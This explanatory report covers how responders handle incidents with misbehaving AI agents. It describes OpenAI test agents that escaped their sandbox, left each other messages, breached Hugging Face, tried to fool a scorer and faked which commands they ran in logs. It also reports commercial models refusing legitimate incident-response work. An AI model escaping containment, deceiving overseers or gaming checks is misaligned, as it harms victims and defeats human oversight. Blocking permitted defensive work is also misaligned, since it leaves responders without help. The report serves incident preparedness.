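# How emergency responders should handle a live incident involving a misbehaving AI system

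## What counts as a misbehaving AI system, and who responds to it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools or machines, with little or no step-by-step human direction. A program that reads tank levels and starts the pumps is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about pumps. An agent working inside a service the public depends on can start doing things nobody told it to do. Someone then has to find out what is happening, decide who may stop the agent, and stop it without causing worse harm.

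A water utility, for example, can have an agent schedule its pumps. The agent reads tank levels, forecasts demand and runs the pumps when electricity is cheap, within pressure limits the engineers have set. A robotaxi company runs a fleet of driverless cars while remote staff watch over many cars at once. A business may also give an agent the credentials to its cloud account (the passwords and digital keys that software uses to prove its identity to other software) so it can repair faults overnight. The cloud agent acts only on computers, but with the right keys it can affect whatever those computers run.

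The operator is the organisation that runs an agent in its own service. The developer is the company that built and trained the AI model inside the agent, and the host is the cloud or data-centre company whose computers run the system. One company can fill more than one role. A robotaxi company, for example, may be both operator and developer, though a water utility will rarely be more than the operator.

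### Four causes that can look alike

Suppose the utility's pumps stop while the tanks are half empty. The AI may have malfunctioned, for example by stopping the pumps because a level sensor was stuck at "full". Someone may have attacked the AI, perhaps through prompt injection, by planting a sentence in a maintenance ticket that the agent read and treated as an instruction. Someone may have deliberately misused an AI, either an employee with a valid login who told the agent to stop the pumps or an outsider who used their own agent to break into the control system. Or the agent may have acted without being told to, for example by rewriting the pressure limit when it found that it could, after engineers had asked for lower power bills.

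The control room gets much the same alarm in each case, but the right next step differs. If a sensor is stuck, a crew can replace it. An attacker may be watching and may change tactics once the utility reacts, so the security team has to find how the attacker got in as well as what was damaged. If someone misused the agent, responders have a person to look for, and the agent may be working as its designers intended. If the agent acted without instructions, there is no intruder to lock out and often no broken part to replace. An agent still pursuing its goal may try another route once somebody blocks the first, and copies of it at other sites may behave the same way.

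In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) reported that 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. (Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that serves the US intelligence agencies.) Those cases came from the public media and predate today's agents, so the figure is a poor estimate of today's share. Attacks that use AI have since become a much larger concern. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) described new guidance on them from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks and infrastructure.

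The causes also overlap. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, drew on eight years of running a public database of AI incidents to sort them into security incidents, misuse and accidents. He argued that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails, because anyone who gets a hosted model to serve a request it is supposed to refuse has defeated a protection. He used Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter, as an example of a security incident, though many people who saw the messages would have called it a malfunction.

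### NIST's two categories and the control incident

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the US government's technical guidance on cybersecurity, took up the sorting problem at a workshop on 14 May 2026. There Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories:

- In an *AI cybersecurity incident* the AI is the object. An adversary compromises, or is about to compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of other systems that depend on it, or of the information they store. Prompt injection, theft of a model and poisoning of its training data belong here.
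- In an *AI-induced incident* the AI is the subject. Its development, use or malfunction causes harm, for reasons other than a breach of its own security.

The second category covers three of the four causes. In it, Raunak and Cihon listed a criminal who uses a model to help make a bioweapon, a model that encourages a user's delusions, operational failures in critical infrastructure, and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. A category this broad gives a fire chief or plant manager little help. The cybersecurity category is better developed, because NIST already had a mature guide to build on, but it also has gaps. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, noted that the working definition NIST shares with CISA fits an AI system that is the victim or target, but not one that an attacker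 uses to deceive people, for example by writing more convincing phishing messages.

Five months later, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) gave the uninstructed cases their own term, "control incident", which is the central idea in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). A control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed those measures, whether explicit or implicit, to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore class an action as instructed if the agent was obeying a planted prompt or a hidden trigger that someone built into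 the model.

Of the four stories about the pumps, only the last, in which the agent rewrote the pressure limit, is a control incident. The stuck sensor led to a bad decision, but the agent stayed within its limits. Someone directed the agent in the cases of the planted ticket and the disloyal employee. Rewriting the pressure limit meets the definition even if no engineer wrote down that the agent must leave it alone, because the agencies' definition covers implicit rules. Covering them is sensible because no operator can list in advance everything an agent should not touch, but people may later dispute what the operator had implied. The meaning of "significant" is also open to dispute, and the agencies left a common scale of severity to future work.

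The agencies also distinguished control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both. If an agent breaks into another company's network without instruction, its operator has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident, which may look to that company like the work of a human hacker. Control incidents don't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacts outside parties or makes payments that nobody approved.

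Under the agencies' October wording, an event can be a control incident whether or not it affects anyone outside. Raunak and Cihon's second category, the AI-induced incident in the May wording, requires that the AI caused harm. An agent that escapes its test environment and damages nothing therefore meets only the October definition. The agencies also add a "near-miss" for events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The October wording is more useful for responders (anyone who acts to limit harm during an incident, from plant operators and security teams to fire crews and government cyber staff) because it gives them grounds to act before anyone gets hurt.

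It is much less useful for a quick diagnosis. To find out whether anyone instructed an action, someone has to review the agent's instructions, the material it read and a record of its steps. Brennen warned that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommended that every AI system have a short-term containment plan for that period before it goes into service. Containment here means stopping the system from doing further harm or spreading, with or without switching it off. A utility with low tanks has hours at best, so its staff will have to act while all four causes are still possible.

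The October practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. This puts a water utility at the edge of the intended audience and a fire department outside it.

The document uses the phrase "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gives SI the definition that US law already gives AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by humans. Even a simple pump scheduler therefore counts as SI. AI companies generally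 use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. In December 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that federal departments' websites used both terms, and that California's governor had told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". State and federal staff at the same incident may therefore use different names for the same machine.

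### The usual phases of response

Security teams commonly divide incident response into phases. NIST's long-standing guide, SP 800-61, had four: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident follow-up. NIST (2025) revised the guide so that response runs through all six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover). The October document groups its ten practices under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote in a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026) that each of the four older phases needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent.

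### The parties, and what each can see and touch

Up to eight kinds of organisation may be involved in one incident. Contracts and technical set-ups vary, so the table shows the usual arrangement.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually touch |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own equipment and alarms, the agent's instructions, whatever logs it chose to keep | The agent's permissions and credentials, the equipment, any manual fallback |
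| Developer | How the model behaved in testing; requests and outputs, if the model runs on the developer's own service | Access to the model on that service, but not a copy that runs elsewhere |
| Host | Accounts, machines and network traffic, with little idea of what they are for | The machines, storage and network connections it rents out |
| Victim | The damage to its own systems or premises | Its own systems and passwords, but not the agent |
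| Local emergency services | The physical scene and the people in danger | Roads, buildings, evacuation and rescue |
| Sector regulator | What companies report to it, often after the event | Licences, rules and, in some sectors, orders |
| CISA | Reports from many victims, and intelligence from other agencies | Warnings, advice and technical help |
| FBI | Evidence it gathers in a criminal investigation | Searches and seizures, with a court's approval |

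The victim may be the operator, its customers, or someone unconnected to either. Local emergency services use the Incident Command System, the standard US method for organising people and decisions at an emergency, but it does not let them see what the software is doing.

At the federal level, the FBI's role is clearest when a person is to blame. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. An agent that acted without anyone's direction doesn't fit that description well, but investigators are unlikely to know on the first day whether someone directed it. NIST has a unit that works with developers, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as industry's primary point of contact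 in the government. The unit's listed duties are testing, standards, voluntary agreements and coordination with other agencies on evaluations, and they don't include running a live emergency.

Saul (2026) advised operators to prepare for incidents by listing every credential an AI system holds, writing down how it fails and where normal-looking behaviour could conceal a compromise, and working out what they can isolate without breaking production. How companies should divide the duties is less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November summary of the May meeting, still lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

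An invented case shows why the division matters. A city water utility runs a pump-scheduling agent on a developer's cloud service. The neighbouring district's pump controls are on a platform the two utilities share. One night, while looking for cheaper power, the agent finds a working credential for the district's side of the platform and starts delaying the district's pumps to free up electricity at the cheapest hour. Water pressure falls in the district, and a hospital there calls the fire department.

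The district suffers the harm. Its staff can run their own pumps by hand, but they cannot stop the agent, and they will probably suspect a hacker. The city utility can withdraw the agent's permissions within minutes, but it has no reason to, because its own tanks are full and its power bill is down. The developer's logs hold the best record of what the agent did and what it had read beforehand. Nobody is checking them, because no one has told the developer that a hospital is short of water. The developer could also cut off the city's account. If it did so without warning, the city's own pumps might lose their schedule while the agent's changes to the district's settings stayed in place. The developer and the victim were also separate companies in the real intrusion of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

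## What happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its security team found an intruder in the company's internal systems. The intruder was a large group of AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking skill. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's servers by combining leaked credentials with software flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

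OpenAI developed and operated the agents, so it faced the control incident, while Hugging Face faced the cybersecurity incident. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, is the fullest record of who noticed what and when. It gives times in UTC.

### The early signs at OpenAI

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a flaw in software. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated set of virtual computers with no direct internet access. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they could all fetch software from the same package server in its research network. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had begun leaving one another notes on that server, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

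In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, an automated search for open connections on other machines. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

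By then OpenAI's responders knew which test the activity came from and roughly what the agents were doing. Under the October definition, the activity would probably already have counted as a control incident. But the agents were being tested on hacking, so their port sweep may well have looked like normal test traffic. OpenAI later admitted that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and it has since promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

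Late on 4 July the agents overloaded the package server, and it went down. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found an administrator account that no employee had created. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had rebuilt it with tighter access and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

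Agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The rebuild had wiped the old board only as a side effect. The leaders handling the outage did not know that board existed, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had seen it again in June. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), an account of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes the company as believing it had fixed the problem.

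The agents were the source of the trouble, and OpenAI itself started them again after the rebuild. A rebuild is a reasonable response to a break-in by an outsider, who then has to find another way in. Some of the agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. The tasks were also the same. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

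OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly in how they describe the early warning signs. It wrote in the technical report that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could". OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not been running it on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

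### Hugging Face finds an intruder

Hugging Face published its own detailed timeline in late July. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The count begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' actions on an outside machine that they used as a base. The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server on 11 July, according to OpenAI, and ran their first commands there later that day.

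In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. In all, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

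All this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July. A language model separates real threats from daily noise in the company's security signals, and several signals taken together pointed to a break-in. The company dated the detection only to "earlier this week". Its security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places the last recorded action just after that.

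The team fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend coverage had been weaker.

By 16 July Hugging Face had also reported the break-in to law enforcement. It contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about its agents, according to a Reuters story published by CTech as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. The FBI declined to comment, and the exact date of Hugging Face's report isn't public.

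In its disclosure, Hugging Face correctly said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. It did not know which model the system used, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses assumed that a hostile person was behind the attack. That was reasonable, since the agents had used stolen credentials and hidden channels much as a criminal group would.

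The mistake made little difference to the clean-up, because changing passwords and rebuilding servers works against any intruder. It mattered for stopping the agents, because Hugging Face could lock them out of its own systems but only OpenAI could switch them off, and nobody had told OpenAI to look. Between 13 and 19 July, agents went on to break into OpenAI's own research systems.

### Commercial models refused to help the investigators

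Hugging Face's analysts wanted AI to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' machines. The analysts had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked it. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work.

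The analysts switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days, and to decipher most of the code that the agents had encrypted. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving their systems.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. It did not ask providers to drop their safeguards. A filter that let through everyone who claimed to be investigating an attack would let attackers through as well. Providers can also vet defenders in advance. OpenAI has a programme for this, but added Hugging Face only after the break-in. A company that hasn't signed up with its provider may discover the problem in the middle of an emergency. Hugging Face had the computers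 and staff to run a large model at short notice. A city water utility would more likely have to hire someone who has them.

### How the two companies found that they had the same incident

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and possible victim to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had described an agent system that seemed to be built on a security-research tool and ran from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI had itself been running a test that fitted this description.

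Accounts differ on the date of that call. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on the Black Hat talk, puts it on 16 July. Reuters' sources said the companies did not discuss the hack until around 20 July, but they may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's own role. OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July, and it is the best evidence available because it is the formal record by the company that made the call.

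At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity by accounts tied to the package server. Investigators linked the activity to ExploitGym but at the time saw no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. They then traced the agents' files to an account on an outside storage service. On 20 July they found credentials belonging to Hugging Face among those files, so they called to have the credentials replaced.

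Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. Its investigators had also found the same outside storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had evidence that was relevant to the other's investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

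A courtesy call about passwords revealed the link between the break-in and OpenAI's agents, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. Both companies had skilled security teams, and Hugging Face had already told the industry what it had seen. A victim that published nothing might have waited much longer to learn where the agents came from.

### Containment took ten days

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI began the stop before it had linked the runs to Hugging Face, which it did the next day. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

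| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test across its research systems |
| 20 July | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 message-board repositories; blocked ExploitGym completely; cut the sandboxes' outbound network access |
| 23 July | Reported all work involving the main model's family shut down, and locked away the model weights (the files that hold a trained model) |
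| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found one more checkpoint, a saved version from the same family that had seen little use, and shut it down |

Responders can learn more from what happened after 20 July. OpenAI had stopped the test within hours, but other copies of the model and related models were still running elsewhere in the company. The shutdown it reported on 23 July missed at least one of them. On 28 July it told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. That may have been true of the prototype itself, but the last checkpoint turned up a day later.

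The first group of agents had also left behind key material. On 19 July a different internal model found it during a separate run and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. Stopping the first agents would not have prevented this, so responders also had to find and remove whatever those agents had made or stolen.

These were easy conditions for a shutdown. ExploitGym was a test, so OpenAI lost research time by stopping it but cut off no customers. The company owned the models and ran the agents, so it needed nobody's permission to turn them off. It also had help from CrowdStrike, a large security firm. Even so, it took ten days to find every version. In the invented water-utility case, three separate organisations would first have to find one another.

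The test setting also makes the case a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary use will behave this way. OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran these trials itself and on the same test, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent running pumps would behave. However, in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

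### The outside review

OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three of them spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had access to the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, which had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

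The reviewers also corrected the motive that both companies had given in July, which was that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. The reviewers found that agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board. At Hugging Face, the agents were mainly looking for information about the automated scorer, because they expected it to check how they had reached an answer and hoped to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Hugging Face had drawn its conclusion from thousands of recorded actions, but it couldn't see the agents' reasoning. A responder in the same position should be cautious about predicting an agent's next target from its apparent goal.

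Investigators also need to be somewhat cautious about the logs. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The reviewers found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but said they could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each side means. Until that is clear, investigators would do well to check an agent's own record against one it could not reach, such as the victim's server logs.

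The review also found that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply a day before the company cut off access. It dropped because a large share of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the reviewers had identified. The reviewers do not know why the runs stopped. The cut-off still mattered, because the remaining agents were copying source code in the early hours of 13 July. But the attack was by then weaker than on 11 July, and an attack on another victim might not weaken before access is cut off.

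The reviewers disclosed weaknesses in their evidence. They had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, though they reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

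For emergency planning, the bigger gap is that the review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. OpenAI itself supplied the account of the 27 June decision and of what its leaders knew on 5 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had not released the exact prompt it gave the agents either. The reviewers reported that the instructions allowed only one specified flaw in each task, which supports calling the attack uninstructed, but outsiders can't check the wording. More may come out through the courts, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident in late August and attorneys general in other states have asked it to preserve its internal documents.

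## What does incident command cover, and where does it fall short?

The responders at OpenAI and Hugging Face were company security staff, and the damage affected only computer systems. If an agent cuts off a town's water or blocks its roads, fire crews and police also respond. In the United States, they organise themselves using the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard set of roles, terms and procedures that any mix of agencies can use in an emergency.

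The Incident Command System (ICS) grew out of the wildfires that crossed southern California in the autumn of 1970. In 13 days the fires killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings. The many departments that fought them used different job titles and radio arrangements, and had no agreed way to decide who was in charge. Fire agencies then built a common system through a programme called FIRESCOPE.

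The system spread to other services after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission that investigated them recommended that local governments should have to adopt ICS to get homeland security money, according to Urgent Communications' *Don't wait for Armageddon*. In 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published the National Incident Management System (NIMS), a wider framework with ICS at its centre. FEMA's *An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* dates the latest edition to 2017 and says it applies to incidents of any cause or size.

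### How incident command works

The first responder to arrive takes command and makes a size-up, a rapid judgement of what the hazard is, whom it threatens and what to do first. That person does every job until others come to share the work. FEMA's *Basic Incident Command System for Initial Response*, a training course, divides the jobs into five functions:

- *Command* sets the objectives and looks after safety, public information and contact with outside organisations.
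- *Operations* does the hands-on work, such as rescue or utility repair.
- *Planning* tracks the situation, writes the plan and tries to see problems coming.
- *Logistics* supplies equipment, communications and food.
- *Finance and administration* handles costs, contracts and claims.

About 95% of incidents need only a commander and a few crews. In a bigger incident, the commander appoints a chief for each function that needs one. Every person reports to a single supervisor, and each supervisor should have about five people (usually three to seven). When a supervisor has too many, the commander adds a layer of supervision, such as divisions, which each cover a geographic area, or groups, which each cover a type of work.

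When no single agency has the authority or resources to run an incident, for example when a chemical fire straddles a county line, the agencies involved can form a unified command. Their commanders work from one post and agree on one set of objectives, but each agency keeps its own legal powers.

A commander's authority comes from existing law and agency policy, or from a senior official who delegates it, ideally in writing. A fire chief probably needs no delegation for a house fire in town, but does need one for an incident outside the chief's jurisdiction or powers. FEMA notes that in private industry the same authority rests with the chief executive.

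Long incidents run in operational periods, often of 12 or 24 hours. During each period, staff hold a fixed series of meetings to produce a plan for the next one. The plan covers what people must do, who is responsible, how they will communicate and what happens if someone gets hurt. Its objectives must be specific, measurable and within the commander's authority. FEMA gives the example of setting up a controlled perimeter within 45 minutes.

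### FEMA's guidance for cyber incidents

FEMA and CISA wrote guidance for emergency managers, the officials who coordinate a city's or state's response to disasters. FEMA's *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023) leaves containing and removing a cyber threat mainly to technical staff. Emergency managers deal with the consequences, such as a town without drinking water, and in some places they also coordinate the whole response.

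FEMA wrote the guide before AI agents were in wide use, but much of it applies to them. It covers human error and equipment failure as well as attacks, and warns that investigators may need days or months to find the cause. An emergency manager can therefore start responding without knowing whether an agent malfunctioned, obeyed an intruder or acted on its own.

One of FEMA's practice scenarios begins with a customer whose tap water smells of bleach. An inspector measures the chlorine by hand and finds far too much, although the control system shows normal levels. The utility tells people not to drink the water while it looks for the cause. The emergency manager opens the operations centre, calls in hazardous-materials crews and helps to distribute drinking water. If an AI agent running the chlorine dosing had caused the problem, nearly all of these steps would be the same. The hand measurement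 would be just as important, because the agent might be producing the normal readings.

FEMA has since redefined emergency management. Gardner (2026) reported in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* that in late September the agency's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, defined it as the "strategic coordination of emergency services", with the aim of keeping people and property safe and essential work running. That definition clearly covers supplying water to a hospital, but getting a software company to stop its agent fits it less naturally.

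China's government classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and the standards committee TC260 has adopted the country's four-stage emergency framework for AI. In the United States, NIMS covers AI incidents only because it applies to incidents of every kind. Naming AI incidents as a category gives planners a reason to prepare for them, but it doesn't show that Chinese responders are better prepared.

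### What carries over to an AI incident

In the hypothetical case of the two water utilities, a city's pump-scheduling agent delays a neighbouring district's pumps and leaves a hospital short of water. Someone has to find tankers, send staff to run the pumps by hand and decide what to tell the public. ICS suits this work well because the crews can do it without understanding the agent.

Shared objectives would also help, because the district wants pressure back, the city wants to keep its pumping schedule, and the security staff want to preserve evidence. FEMA ranks life safety first, stabilising the incident second and property third, so the hospital's water pressure comes before the city's power bill. A unified command could set the objective "restore normal pressure at the hospital by 6 p.m." and hold everyone to it.

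Engineers from the operator and developer can also serve in ICS as technical specialists, advisers with skills the incident requires, who usually start in the planning section. An engineer in that role can explain what the agent is doing but may have no authority to make commitments for the company. ICS uses the term "agency representative" for someone whose organisation has authorised them to make decisions about its part in the response. A commander should ask the developer for someone with that authority, who will probably have to take part by telephone.

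Preparation makes that person easier to find. FEMA tells planners to list the critical services in their area, the systems each one depends on, and a support contact for every vendor. It also tells them to check what help each support contract provides during an incident. A district that had followed this advice would have had a phone number for the company behind the shared control platform. That company could have seen whose credential was changing the settings.

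FEMA recommends that people who suspect a malicious incident report it through a channel outside the affected systems, such as an unconnected phone. The same precaution makes sense with an agent, which might be able to read the utility's email and find the plan to stop it.

Under ICS, agencies give the public a single message, and the commander approves what they release. FEMA advises them to focus on the effects and on what people can do, and to blame nobody until qualified investigators and federal partners are sure. This is sound advice for an AI incident, because early guesses are likely to be wrong, as Hugging Face's were. But Hugging Face also published a description that matched OpenAI's test, and a developer might not recognise its own agent if the command withholds every technical detail. The command can reduce that risk by describing the agent's behaviour, publicly or through CISA,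 without blaming anyone.

### Where it falls short

ICS is built around a physical site. FEMA makes the commander responsible for operations "at the incident site", and the size-up includes entrance and exit routes and whether to isolate the area. In the water case, the hospital is in the district, but the stolen access is on a shared platform and the agent runs on a developer's servers that may be several states away, so police could seal off every pump station without affecting the agent.

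ICS can partly adapt, because a commander may organise people by function. One group could restore the water while another worked with the companies to contain the agent. NIMS also extends beyond the scene. The structures FEMA lists include emergency operations centres, which support responders from a distance, and multi-agency coordination groups. These would help if copies of one agent failed in ten towns at once, but somebody would first have to notice that the ten water problems had the same cause.

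The lack of power over the companies is harder to fix. A unified command doesn't change anyone's legal powers, and a mayor can delegate to a fire chief only the authority the mayor already has. FEMA's course states that a unified command can allocate resources "regardless of ownership or location", but this refers to the people, equipment and supplies available for assignment to the incident, so it doesn't give the command authority over a distant data centre. By FEMA's test, "stop the agent by 6 p.m." is not a valid objective for a commander who has no authority over the agent. The commander can ask the developer to stop it, but ICS does not settle who, if anyone, could order the developer to do so.

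The right people may not join the command. Under ICS, the organisation with primary responsibility for an incident establishes command. On the night of the water shortage, that would be the district or its fire department, and either would know only that pressure was low. The city utility would have no reason to join, so the command would lack the party best placed to withdraw the agent's permissions.

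An agent can also do a great deal between two planning meetings. The actions investigators recovered at Hugging Face averaged nearly 2,000 per 12-hour period.

That rate somewhat overstates the problem. Many of an agent's actions are trivial, a wildfire also spreads between planning meetings, and ICS lets crews act before anyone has written a plan. The bigger difference is that firefighters can usually see where the fire has gone, while responders can follow an agent only through its effects and through logs, which the operator, developer or host may hold.

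Gruetzemacher (2026) pointed out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some incidents could develop faster than people can make decisions. For accidental losses of control, he proposed "circuit-breakers", automatic interventions set up in advance, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. He was writing about catastrophes far worse than a water shortage, but a utility can apply the idea cheaply. The district could set its pump controllers to ignore outside commands whenever a tank falls below a certain level. Circuit-breakers are less effective against an agent that works around whatever blocks it. For a system that deliberately resists human control, Gruetzemacher recommended a planned series of increasingly severe measures, but people would have to authorise them, which brings back the delay that circuit-breakers are meant to avoid.

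### The dispute over ICS outside the fire service

Researchers debated the limits of ICS long before AI agents existed. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, studied its use in nine disasters to which FEMA had sent urban search-and-rescue teams. They found that it was useful for a range of response work, and that it worked best when its users already formed a community and the demands were routine to them. They concluded that the federal attempt to make ICS a comprehensive principle of disaster management "probably will not succeed as intended".

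An AI incident would probably meet neither condition. The fire chief and the developer's engineers are unlikely to have met, and the work would be new to both. But the study is only indirect evidence, because Buck and colleagues looked at disasters with a physical site and at teams that specialise in collapsed buildings.

A critic writing for FireRescue1, a trade site for firefighters, argued that NIMS wrongly assumes the right system and the right people can control anything and predict what will happen next. Disasters are often unpredictable, and an agent that changes its approach when blocked could be even harder to predict. But the criticism doesn't justify ruling out ICS altogether, because commanders expect some of their predictions to fail and rewrite the plan every operational period.

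Defenders of ICS reply that agencies get poor results because they use it badly or too little. An article in Domestic Preparedness cited a Johns Hopkins University review of Baltimore's response to the unrest of April 2015. The reviewers found deficiencies in how the city had trained for and used ICS. They recommended that police deployments follow its basic principles, including a clear chain of command and a manageable number of people under each supervisor. The article also criticized agencies for paying more attention to the federal requirement to adopt NIMS than to whether their staff can do the jobs.

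The Baltimore review partly supports the defenders. It is evidence that a police department used ICS poorly, but it can't show how much better the city would have done with more training. Training could also provide some of what Buck and colleagues found missing, since people who rehearse together get to know one another and the work. But a fire department will find it much harder to arrange joint training with a developer that has customers in every state than with its local water utility.

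## What have driverless cars taught fire and police crews?

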